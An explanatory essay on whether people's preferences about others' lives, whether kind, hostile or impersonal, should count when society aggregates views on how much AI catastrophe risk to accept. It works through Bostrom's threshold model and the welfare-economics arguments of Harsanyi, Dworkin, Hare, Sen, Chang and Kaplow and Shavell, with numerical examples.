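# Should people's willingness to risk other lives count when society decides how much AI catastrophe risk to accept?

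## How one person's acceptance of AI risk involves everyone else

Advanced AI may bring very large benefits, including cures for most diseases and much longer lives, but it may also cause a catastrophe that kills most or all of humanity. Governments and companies that build it, or let others build it, have to decide how high a chance of catastrophe to accept in exchange for the benefits. One way to decide is to ask people how much risk they would accept and combine their answers. But a person who accepts this risk accepts it for everyone, including those who would refuse it. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether people's wishes about other people's lives should count in this calculation.

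Medicine is a simpler case because a patient who takes a dangerous drug bears the danger alone. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that cut the yearly relapse rate by about 68% compared with a placebo. Within months the agency received reports of two patients with a usually fatal brain infection, and the manufacturer suspended sales. In *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk*, the FDA's Robert Temple (2014) recalled that patients at a March 2006 hearing asked to have the drug back, knowing it could kill them. By then the company had counted about three infections among 3,000 patients. An advisory committee unanimously sided with the patients, and the drug returned that June under tight restrictions. Patients who thought the risk too high could decline the drug, and other people's decisions to take it did not put them in more danger.

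Patients differ a good deal in how much risk they will accept. Tur, Tintoré and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*, asked 114 people on the drug how willing they would be, from 0 to 10, to stay on a treatment at five levels of yearly risk of a serious side effect. The average score fell from 8.85 at a risk of 1 in 2 million to 3.01 at 1 in 50. At the highest risk, the standard deviation (3.36) exceeded the average, so some patients would have continued fairly willingly and others would have stopped at once.

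Health researchers can express such attitudes as a single number. *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives* defines the "maximum acceptable risk" as the highest risk patients would tolerate in exchange for a given benefit. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* studied people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Those willing to trade risk against benefit would accept up to an 8% chance of death from the treatment for two more years without a relapse.

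Unlike any of these patients, a person who votes to build a dangerous AI cannot take the risk alone. If the AI kills everyone, it kills the people who voted against it and the children who had no vote. The risk is shared, meaning everyone gets the same outcome at once, so nobody can opt out.

### Basic terms

An *aggregator* is any rule that turns many people's preferences or welfare into one social ranking of policies. The best-known example is adding up everyone's utility. An *accepted-risk threshold* is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person or a society still prefers to go ahead. It corresponds to the maximum acceptable risk in the medical studies.

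A person's threshold for accepting AI risk depends on what the person cares about. A *self-regarding preference* is about one's own life, survival and enjoyment. An *other-regarding preference* is about what happens to other people. It may be kind, as when a grandmother wants her grandchildren to grow up, or hostile, as when an embittered man wants his neighbours not to outlive him. An *impersonal preference*, such as the wish that humanity should continue, is about the world rather than any particular living person.

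A patient with multiple sclerosis may well think of a spouse or child before agreeing to take natalizumab, but the drug endangers only the patient's body. In a vote on a shared risk, the voter's survival, other people's survival and the future of humanity all depend on the same event, so a single "yes" or "no" combines the voter's feelings about all three.

### The simplest threshold

Suppose that a person cares only about living longer and values every year equally. The person has L₀ years left without AI and L₁ years left if AI succeeds, while a failure brings immediate death. If the probability of failure is p, going ahead gives an expected (1 − p) × L₁ years, and staying without AI gives L₀. The gamble lengthens expected life when

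(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, which is the same as p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

The risk of death at which someone breaks even depends only on the ratio of the two lifespans. It is 50% if their remaining life would double and 90% if it would grow tenfold.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applied this formula to the world's population. His "go/no-go model" compares immediately launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with never launching it. He set L₀ at 40 years, roughly the difference between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). For L₁, he supposed that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

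That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success brought only 20 extra years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the same formula would give 33%. Bostrom also allows for better lives by weighting the years with and without success by their quality. If each of the 60 years were twice as good as a year is now, the threshold would rise to 67%.

Bostrom rejects the common comparison of developing AI to Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition. On this view, forgoing AI is not a safe option, since everyone now alive will die of something. The surgery comparison shows why a high threshold for acceptable risk can be rational. But heart patients decide only about their own lives, whereas anyone who accepts AI risk accepts it for everyone else too.

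Bostrom acknowledges that the simple model leaves a lot out. It treats a person's 1,390th year as just as valuable as their 30th, though few people would stake their lives on a coin flip for double their remaining years. A later version gives each further year slightly less value than the one before, with a degree of curvature taken from health economics. In the go/no-go case, that curvature alone would lower the threshold only from 97% to about 93%. The simple model also ignores the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk, which Bostrom considers in the rest of the paper.

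The larger omission is what people want besides years of life. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the impersonal perspective, which also considers future generations, for later work. In a footnote, Bostrom grants that people's stated preferences may differ from what would best serve their own survival, because they may care about relatives or posterity, hope for profit or glory, or simply be mistaken. The forum version opens with a warning that anyone who wants the best timeline all things considered must weigh other important factors too. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy still objected that the surgery comparison gives the decision to a social planner and leaves out the patient's own preferences, such as wanting the world not to end.

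Another footnote shows how much the omission matters. In it, Bostrom remarks that the probability of doom can stand, more generally, for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everybody dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living on for centuries. The two are equivalent for someone who cares only about their own survival and does not know which group they will be in, but they are very different for someone who wants humanity to continue.

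### Ann, Ben and Cara

An average also leaves out the differences between people. Bostrom points out that old, sick or poor people have less to lose and so should, other things equal, want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people.

Without AI, Ann, who is 80, has 8 years left to live, Ben has 40, and Cara, a child, has 75. If AI succeeds, each of them lives another 100 years, and if it fails, all three die immediately. The table applies the formula to each person and then to their combined years. The last two columns show what happens if the risk of failure is 40%.

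| | Years left without AI | Years left if AI succeeds | Threshold | Expected years at a 40% risk | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 100 | 92% | 60 | +52 |
| Ben | 40 | 100 | 60% | 60 | +20 |
| Cara | 75 | 100 | 25% | 60 | −15 |
| All three | 123 | 300 | 59% | 180 | +57 |

A society that considered only total expected life-years would accept any risk below 59%. At exactly 59%, each of the three expects 41 more years, so Ann gains 33, Ben gains 1 and Cara loses 34. Ann's and Ben's gains offset Cara's loss in the total, but Cara receives none of the years they gain.

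If the gamble were a drug that each person could take or refuse, nobody would need to add up everyone's expected years to make a decision. At a 40% risk, Ann and Ben would take it and Cara would refuse. Each would have what they prefer, and the expected total would be 195 years, 15 more than under the shared gamble. Cara loses all 15 of those years under the shared gamble because she can't opt out.

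The thresholds in the table are self-regarding, since each depends only on the person's own years. If asked how much risk society should accept, Ann might well give an answer other than 92%. She may love Cara and want her to grow up, and Bostrom notes that an old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake. She may want humanity to outlast her whatever happens to the three of them. Or she may resent the young and be a little less troubled by their deaths. Any of these feelings would change her answer, so an aggregator that uses her answer also counts those feelings. The alternative is to use only the 92%, which leaves out what Ann wants for Cara even though it helps decide whether Cara lives.

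### Thresholds in public debate

People have begun to state thresholds of this kind in public. In a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. Some readers took this for an estimate of the danger. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that the risk one would accept is separate from the risk one expects, though he put the expected risk at about 2% as well. He favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

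The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports a broader form of the Faust parameter, the probability of extinction below which Aaronson sees no sufficient reason to halt AI development. This version also counts the chance that AI will save humanity from other dangers as a benefit. Häggström argues that companies need the public's democratic consent before they run such risks. He also warns that if a 2% risk is acceptable for one new model, it would seem to be acceptable for the next one too, and for every competitor's. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance that humanity survives falls below one half at the 35th release.

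Aaronson's 2% and Bostrom's 97% answer different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that Aaronson is more cautious. Bostrom's number comes from life expectancy alone. Aaronson's is one person's overall judgement about a risk to everyone in return for a benefit to everyone. He did not separate the part about his own life from the part about other people's, so an aggregation that counts only self-regarding preferences could not use his number as it stands.

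In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reported that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

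Much of the dispute that followed was about the size of the risk. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who spoke of a "doom loop", and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill everyone. Other critics suspected that the companies were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. But The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Coxon also objected to private companies making this decision alone, and that objection does not depend on the exact probability.

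Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observed that in ordinary life almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. For drugs this is too strong, since some of the myeloma patients would accept 8% for two good years. Ann, Ben and even Cara, whose threshold is 25%, would also accept a 10% risk if they looked only at their own expected years. People horrified by 10% may doubt that AI will give them anything like a century of extra life, or they may dislike gambling with the years they have. They may also be thinking of their children or the end of humanity, or object that nobody asked them. An aggregator that counts only self-regarding preferences would include the doubts about the benefit and the dislike of gambling, but not the other reasons.

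There are four main positions on whether people's willingness to risk other lives should count. The first adds up every preference, including Ann's wish to live, her love for Cara, her resentments and her hopes for humanity. The economist John Harsanyi would count Ann's love for Cara but exclude hostile preferences, such as malice and envy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would count only what Ann wants for herself and exclude all her preferences about other people, even the kind ones. Others would require consent instead of adding up preferences, so that no total of expected years, however large, could by itself justify exposing Cara to the risk.

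## The case for counting every preference

The simplest aggregator adds up everything people want, whatever their reasons. The alternative is to *filter* preferences, removing some before adding up the rest. The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this "laundering preferences".

Anyone who excludes some preferences has to decide which ones should count. In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000), the Harvard legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell ask who would make that choice and on what grounds. A rule against all preferences about other people would exclude sadism, but also love for one's children and concern for people in distress. Excluding preferences can also backfire. If society ignores a sadist's pleasure, he looks worse off than he is, and an egalitarian rule might then give him extra resources, some of which he could spend on cruelty.

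These objections matter a great deal for AI, because much of what people stand to lose in a catastrophe is the people they care about. A father may care more about his children reaching old age than about living an extra century himself. A total that includes only his own years would not reflect his preferences.

The full sum also includes the people who would refuse. The total of +57 at a 40% risk includes Cara's 15 lost years, and adding her fear and her parents' fear for her would lower it further. Someone who hopes to see Cara harmed can therefore get his way only if the gains on his side exceed her loss and the distress of everyone who cares about her.

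### Hare's defence

The philosopher R. M. Hare accepted that a full sum of people's desires has to include cruel ones. He defended this in "Ethical theory and utilitarianism", reprinted in Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Hare held that a moral judgement must give equal weight to the equal interests of everyone affected. To make one, you imagine being in each person's situation, with that person's desires. Your own ideals count only because you are one of the people affected, so you can't exclude a desire because you find it vile. However, Hare counted only the desires people would have if they were well informed and clear-headed.

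Hare conceded that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to be satisfied if it were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering that satisfying it would cause, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong. He also argued that a sadist's victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, that sadists can often find other pleasures or even be cured, and that permitting torture has enormous side effects.

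Hare also offered an explanation of why the concession sounds monstrous. He thought people do most of their moral thinking with simple principles learned in childhood, which work well in the situations people usually face. They need slower, fully informed thinking to choose those principles and to handle cases the principles don't fit. He thought our horror at giving the Nazi's preferences any weight comes from the simple principles and so proves nothing about such a far-fetched case.

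The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that the case doesn't require fantastic desires if there are enough people. However mild each Nazi's satisfaction and however great each victim's suffering, the total satisfaction from persecution exceeds the total suffering if Nazis outnumber victims by enough.

The same thing can happen with AI risk. At a 60% risk, just above the 59% threshold for the three people's combined years, Ann gains 32 expected years, Ben breaks even and Cara loses 35. The total is −3, so the gamble should not go ahead. Now suppose 100 people are in Ben's position, and each gets satisfaction worth a thousandth of a year for every year Cara loses. Together they add 3.5, which raises the total to +0.5, so the gamble goes ahead. Giving hostile preferences a tenth of their normal weight would not solve the problem, since 1,000 such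 people would have the same effect. Chang concludes that a filter has to exclude such preferences entirely.

A defender of the full sum can answer that it counts kindness too. If Ann valued each of Cara's years at a tenth of one of her own, Ann's concern would cancel the malice of all 100 people. But Cara's safety would then depend partly on how many people love her.

Hare later suggested that institutions should discourage harmful desires in the hope that people will give them up. Chang answers that genocide would be wrong even if the hatred behind it could never change. He adds that Hare shows only that our intuitions about strange cases might be mistaken, not that they are. A gamble with every human life is also a highly unusual case, so under Hare's own theory, we should judge it with the slower kind of thinking, in which every desire counts at full strength. Across billions of people,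 even very faint desires can add up to a large total.

### Redistribution and torture

Sen's objection is about where the satisfaction comes from. Chang reports Sen's example, and the numbers are added here for illustration. A poor man has a utility of 4 and a rich man has 10. In one possible future, the government taxes the rich man to help the poor man, and their utilities become 7 and 8. In another, it leaves their money alone but lets the poor man torture the rich man. The poor man enjoys this so much that their utilities are again 7 and 8.

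The total rises from 14 to 15 either way, and each man has the same utility in both futures. Anyone who judges policies by utilities alone, a view called *welfarism*, therefore has to rank the two futures equally, whether they add up utilities or give extra weight to the worse off. Sen thought it highly questionable to give joy from torturing the same weight as enjoyment of food or shelter.

Hare could reply, plausibly, that torture would never produce those numbers in practice. But AI risk can raise the same problem with much milder feelings. The 3.5 units that made the 60% gamble acceptable came from dislike of Cara, though the full sum would be the same if they had come from 100 people's hope that AI will cure diseases in other countries.

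### When everyone wants what the filter forbids

The strongest argument for counting every preference is that filtering preferences can overrule everybody at once. Suppose a gamble would lower a parent's well-being by 3 units and raise her sick child's by 1. The parent weighs her child's well-being four times as heavily as her own, so she values the child's gain at 4.

| | Own gain or loss | Value placed on the other's gain | Overall |
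|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| Child | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | −2 | +4 | +2 |

Both want the gamble, but a government that counted only the first column would get −2 and forbid it. That would violate the *Pareto principle*, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should rank the first higher.

Filtering can also impose a risk that nobody wants. Suppose 1,000 people each have 40 years left without AI and 100 if it succeeds. At a 50% risk of extinction, each expects to gain 10 years. But each also cares about humanity's survival, and regards a 50% chance of losing it as equivalent to losing 15 years of their own life. Everyone therefore opposes the gamble, which leaves each of them worse off by the equivalent of 5 years. The filtered total favours it, because it excludes their concern for humanity and counts only the 10,000 years they expect to gain.

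Sen had found a related conflict in 1970, now known as the liberal paradox. A prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would rather nobody read it, but he would read it to keep it from the lewd man. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more. If each man may decide whether he reads the book, the lewd man reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. Yet both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so the ranking is circular.

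Sen concluded that the Pareto principle cannot hold in every case. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams argue that a wish about one's own reading may deserve more weight than a stronger wish about someone else's reading. This argument is more convincing when applied to the prude than to the parent, because her concern for her child is hardly meddling.

Kaplow and Shavell drew the opposite conclusion from Sen's. Their 2001 paper, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argues that any standard not based solely on people's utilities will sometimes favour a policy that everyone likes less. Their proof adds a tiny benefit for everyone, and Sen's two futures can illustrate it. Someone who filters out sadism ranks the taxed society above the torturing one, although each man's utility is the same in both. If both men in the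 torturing society then get an extra penny, each is slightly better off there than in the taxed society, so both prefer it. But if the objection to sadism has any real weight, a penny can't outweigh it, and the person who filters out sadism still chooses the taxed society.

The argument assumes *continuity*, meaning that a tiny change in a good such as money can't cause a sudden jump in the social ranking. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in a reply to critics under the same title, explain that the argument applies to any principle that makes a society's choices depend on something besides its members' utilities. A filter is such a principle because it gives some preferences less weight than the people who hold them do.

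### Fairness that people can waive

Chang tries to keep both filtering and the Pareto principle. He treats fairness as a right that people can give up, building on the philosopher Allan Gibbard's answer to the liberal paradox. The filtered ranking sets the default, but if everyone prefers another option, they waive their right to it and society ranks the other option higher. Chang argues that fairness rules exist to settle conflicts between people, so they don't apply when nobody invokes them.

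The parent and child could then take their gamble. But suppose it also leaves a neighbour 1 unit worse off, and he objects. The full sum is +1, so a rule that counts everything would still allow the gamble. Because agreement is no longer unanimous, Chang's rule uses the filtered total, which is now −3, and forbids it. The rule lets the parent's love for her child justify a sacrifice of her own, but not one imposed on the neighbour.

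Kaplow and Shavell (2000) reply that a gain of a penny for each person would then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang's *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000) answers that this happens only when everyone agrees to the exchange. But if one person loses a penny, that person may be paying for someone else's preferences. The sudden change in the weight given to unfairness seems acceptable, because it occurs exactly where an option no longer leaves anyone worse off.

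Kaplow and Shavell's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that under Chang's rule the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. If the lewd man can't read the book's language, the rule ranks nobody reading the book above the prude reading it. If he finds a dictionary, the prude will agree to read the book to keep it from him, and the ranking reverses. Kaplow and Shavell call this dependence absurd. Chang thinks it follows naturally from letting people trade their rights, since what someone will give up depends on what would happen otherwise.

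Neither reply refutes the theorem. Kaplow and Shavell regard continuity and *independence* (the requirement that a third option not affect the ranking of two others) as basic requirements of consistency. Chang shows that someone who rejects either one can filter preferences without overruling a unanimous public. So the Pareto principle alone does not require society to count every preference.

### Unanimity about a worldwide risk

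The world's people will almost certainly never all agree to gamble on AI. Cara refuses at a 40% risk, and a single refusal prevents unanimity. Chang expects at least one person to object to almost any departure from the fair default, because someone will believe in the fairness principle and someone else will do better under the default. And infants can't agree to anything. Unanimous refusal is just as unlikely, since a few people like Ann would want to go ahead at almost any risk. Chang therefore suggests that in practice society should usually follow the filtered ranking unless it can readily identify an alternative that everyone prefers.

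Kaplow and Shavell consider the rarity of unanimity irrelevant, because their argument is about which standards are acceptable in principle. That is a fair reply to someone who filters preferences without exception, and a parent and child could well face the choice in the table. It has less force against Chang, who already makes an exception when everyone agrees.

The more serious difficulty for Chang is near-unanimity. Suppose that one of the 1,000 people who opposed the 50% gamble instead cares nothing for humanity's survival. He gains 10 from the chance of a longer life and wants to go ahead, while the other 999 each lose 5 overall. The full sum is −4,985, which counts against the gamble. The filtered total is still +10,000, so going ahead remains the default. Because one person now prefers that default, the other 999 can't waive it and would have to bear a risk of extinction that they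 reject.

Chang also sketches a looser rule, which would allow a departure from the default if the full sum favours it and everyone who would lose in purely personal terms agrees. This would stop uninvolved people from blocking the parent and child merely because they disapprove. It doesn't help the 999, because the lone supporter would lose 10 expected years if the gamble were cancelled and would not agree. Counting every preference would prevent the gamble, but under the same method, 100 people's faint dislike of Cara can determine whether her life is put at risk.

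## Harsanyi's exclusion of hostile preferences

John Harsanyi wanted to add up people's preferences but exclude malicious ones. He also gave the best-known argument for adding up preferences at all. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had taken that step for granted.

### Why a rational society adds up utilities

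In a theorem he published in 1955, Harsanyi assumed that each person, and society as a whole, ranks gambles by expected utility: the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. He also assumed the Pareto principle, so that if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, society does too. It follows that society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

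U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is person i's utility from outcome x, and the weights w do not depend on the outcome. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because morality should match the choice of someone who had an equal chance of being anyone.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the reasoning by dividing fruit between two people, but it applies equally to lives. Suppose Ann and Cara each care only about their own survival. One coin toss decides whether both live or both die. Another decides which one lives. Each has a 50% chance of living either way, so neither prefers one toss, and by the Pareto principle society must rank the two tosses equally. The value of both living plus the value of neither living therefore equals the value of only Ann living plus the value of only Cara living. If the value of neither living is zero, saving both has the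 same value as saving only Ann plus saving only Cara.

Bostrom relied on a similar equivalence when he treated a 97% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 97% of people. The equivalence fails if Ann loves Cara or hopes that humanity will continue, because that gives her a reason to prefer one toss to the other. The theorem can still cover her, but her utility then includes what happens to Cara. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, Harsanyi's proof assumes nothing about the nature of individual well-being, so anyone who uses the sum still has to decide which preferences to include.

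### Three kinds of preference

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that those who combine people's preferences are often unclear about which kind they mean. *Welfare preferences* concern only a person's own welfare. *All-things-considered preferences* are overall judgements, which include moral and social concerns. *Elicited preferences* are the answers people give to whatever question a researcher asks. For example, if most users say they would enjoy an AI model that can write copyrighted stories, their answers are evidence about their immediate welfare, but not about whether they think such a model is right, all things considered.

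Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think Harsanyi's theorem applies most intuitively to welfare preferences. Ann's welfare preference gives a threshold of 92%, but her all-things-considered threshold might be 40% because she wants Cara to grow up. A pollster who asks Ann how much AI risk she would accept could get either number.

People can lose out when their answer to one question is treated as an answer to another. *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (Sobel 1998) discusses a case in which Iago and Desdemona share a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would also happily take the whole cake if the rest would go to waste, but she asks for an even split because she thinks it is fair. A mediator who splits the difference between their requests gives Iago three-quarters. Desdemona answered honestly about how to divide the cake, but the mediator treated her answer as a measure of what she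 wanted for herself. Ann could make the same complaint if a government treated her 40% as a measure of what she stood to gain from AI.

### Correcting mistakes

In his essay for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi adjusted people's preferences in two ways before adding them up. He first replaced their "manifest" preferences, which they act on, with their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind.

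In a December 1992 working paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi renamed these "informed preferences". In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that he wrongly believes is the best one. It won't work against his type of pneumonia, so his informed preference is for the medicine that would. Harsanyi also set aside preferences that aren't really a person's own, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands many times a day.

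These corrections still rely on the person's own preferences. Harsanyi held that the only standard for what is good or bad for someone is what that person wants, a principle he called *preference autonomy*. On this view, Ron's choice of medicine is a mistake only because he wants to get well.

For AI risk, correcting mistaken preferences could matter more than excluding malicious ones. Ben has 40 years left and would accept a risk of up to 60% if he expected success to give him 100 years. If success would really give him only 60, he would accept at most 33% if he knew that. But nobody knows how many years AI would add. Harsanyi accepted that an observer can judge someone's informed preferences only by the best information the observer has, so observers with different information may judge the same person's preferences differently.

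The same problem arises with the probability of catastrophe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the theorem requires everyone to have the same beliefs. A government could meet that requirement by working out everyone's informed preferences from a single official estimate of the risk, but it would then be replacing the judgement of anyone who thought the estimate badly wrong with its own.

### Excluding malice

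Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they were a person's true preferences. He did so because correcting a person's mistakes would not remove every cruel desire. A sadist, for example, may know exactly how much his victim suffers and want to hurt him more because of it.

In the earlier case, 100 people dislike Cara, and each gains satisfaction worth a thousandth of a year for every year she loses. If society counts their dislike, it cancels a tenth of every year of her life, in effect giving her a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. With 1,000 such people her weight would be zero, and with 2,000 it would be −1, so society would treat each year she lived as a loss. If society excludes their dislike, her weight is 1 however many of them there are.

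Harsanyi argued that all our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and human sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige you to help him hurt someone else out of malice. Someone who feels malice still belongs to the moral community, but, in Harsanyi's phrase, "not with his whole personality". Harsanyi would ignore his hostile feelings but count his wishes for food, health and a long life like anyone else's.

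Harsanyi's argument is most plausible as a rule against desires whose aim is to harm someone else. Harm to another person can't fully explain the exclusion, because utilitarians often think that goodwill towards one person justifies harming another, as when a government taxes a rich man to help a poor one. The poor man would be just as happy if the money came from somewhere else. But in Sen's other example, the poor man enjoys torturing the rich man, so the rich man's pain is what he wants.

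Even so, it is not obvious why someone who sympathizes with a person should ignore part of what that person wants. Elsewhere in the same essay, Harsanyi says we compare people's utilities by imagining ourselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes and psychological make-up. If we imagine being the sadist in this way, we also imagine enjoying the cruelty. Someone with an equal chance of being the sadist or his victim would then give weight to both, as Hare did. Harsanyi's impartial chooser therefore seems to count malicious preferences, so Harsanyi needs some other reason to exclude them.

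Harsanyi's best reply is that goodwill means wishing people well, not wanting whatever they want. You can be a loyal friend without helping your friend take revenge. This is a reasonable account of goodwill, but it brings a moral judgement into the theory before any preferences are added up. Sobel makes this point about several utilitarians who screen preferences, including Harsanyi.

Sobel would rather let people choose for themselves. Under his "autonomy principle", everyone has a fixed amount of moral weight and decides which of their concerns it should support, knowing how society will combine it with other people's. He compares someone who ignores that choice to a waiter who hears a customer order salad, asks what she would want if health didn't matter, and brings her ice cream. A man who hated humanity could put all his weight behind extinction, but would then have none left for his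 own survival. This limits each such person's influence, but not the combined influence of many. Sobel allows that if society should sometimes override people's choices, the most likely reasons for doing so favour counting something narrower, such as basic needs or preferences that are not antisocial.

Like other filters, excluding malice can overrule everybody at once. Suppose two neighbours hate each other so much that each values the other's loss of a year of life as much as two extra years of their own. A policy that shortens both lives by a year leaves each of them one year ahead by their own reckoning, so both want it. Harsanyi leaves out the value each places on the other's loss, so his total is −2 years and he would reject the policy. To keep his theorem, he has to apply the Pareto principle only to the preferences that remain after filtering. But overruling two spiteful neighbours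 seems far less troubling than overruling a parent who wants to make a sacrifice for her sick child.

### Harsanyi's later view

Sobel reports that Harsanyi later excluded kind preferences as well, in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), a chapter in a collection of essays on Hare. There, Harsanyi closely followed Dworkin, who would exclude all preferences about the goods and opportunities that other people get.

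Harsanyi confirmed the change in a note to his 1992 working paper. He wrote that the social total should leave out all "external preferences", Dworkin's term, and referred readers to a paper he had published in 1986. He may therefore have changed his mind even before 1988. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, cites a similar statement from 1995 and presumes that Harsanyi wanted to avoid counting some people's interests more than once.

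He needed a new reason of this sort because his argument from goodwill works only against hostile preferences, and Ann's love for Cara is itself a form of goodwill. Harsanyi still did not think such love was disguised selfishness. In the 1992 paper, he insisted that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, not their own.

The same note covers "extraneous" preferences, meaning those about the distant future or remote parts of the universe. Harsanyi thought sensible people would give these very little weight in their own lives, and he was sure society should leave them out. A hope that humanity will still exist in 10,000 years would therefore not count.

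The change in Harsanyi's rule could reverse the decision for the 1,000 people who each expect to gain 10 years from a gamble with a 50% risk of extinction, but whose concern for humanity's survival outweighs that gain. Their concern is not hostile, so his 1982 rule would count it and reject the gamble by a margin of 5,000 years. If his later rule excludes all of their concern, only the 10,000 years they expect to gain would count, and the rule would accept the gamble.

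Ng thinks excluding every feeling about other people goes too far, because a mother's grief at her child's death is real suffering. He would count all happiness and unhappiness that people actually feel, whatever the cause. But that also seems to mean counting a sadist's pleasure, which Harsanyi's original rule was meant to exclude.

### Who counts as hostile

Harsanyi gave no precise test of hostility in the 1982 essay. He mentioned that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, but complained that Nelson offered no clear criterion either, and left the problem for another occasion. Harsanyi's examples and his argument from goodwill suggest asking whether a person wants someone else to be harmed or merely accepts the harm in order to get something else.

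Suppose a misanthrope would welcome human extinction and, because of this, says he would accept a 95% risk of it. He has 20 years left to live, or 100 if AI succeeds. Harsanyi would exclude his hatred but still count his interest in his own life. Based on that interest alone, the highest risk he would accept is 80%.

A dying patient who hopes that AI will find a cure is in a different position. If he has one year to live without the cure and 100 with it, his threshold is 99%. He would accept a very high risk to Cara, but he doesn't want her to die and would gladly take the cure without endangering anyone. His preference isn't sadistic, envious, resentful or malicious, so it counts in full under Harsanyi's 1982 rule.

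The rule therefore changes the decision only when people's dislike of someone would have determined it. At a 60% risk, excluding the 100 people's dislike of Cara lowers the total from +0.5 to −3, which stops the gamble. At a 40% risk, the total for Ann, Ben and Cara is +57 without counting anyone's dislike, so the gamble goes ahead and Cara still loses 15 expected years.

Harsanyi might even have given the patient's wish extra priority, because he treated the risks people take as evidence of how much they want something. He reasoned that if a man pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1,000, winning must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing the $5, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit for a car. By the same reasoning, someone who risks his life to escape a government that bars him from university must want an education very much, and society should give that desire high priority.

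By the same reasoning, Ann's 92% threshold implies that what she might gain matters to her 11.5 times as much as the 8 years she might lose. This inference works because she is risking her own life. Someone who would accept a 92% risk to Cara alone in return for a cure might want the cure desperately, or might not care much about Cara.

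## Dworkin's exclusion of all preferences about other people

Harsanyi's argument from goodwill could exclude malice but not love. Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude both, and he argued from equality instead. He thought a government fails to treat people as equals if what they get depends on how much other people like them.

### Personal and external preferences

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), which Chang quotes at length, Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences* from *external preferences*. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some goods or opportunities, while an external preference is about the goods and opportunities other people get.

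Someone can want a policy for both personal and external reasons. Dworkin's example is a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant's preference for the exclusion is personal if he wants it because it improves his own chances of getting in, and external if he wants it because he has contempt for black people and dislikes the races mixing. Dworkin would ignore the contempt but still count the applicant's wish for a place.

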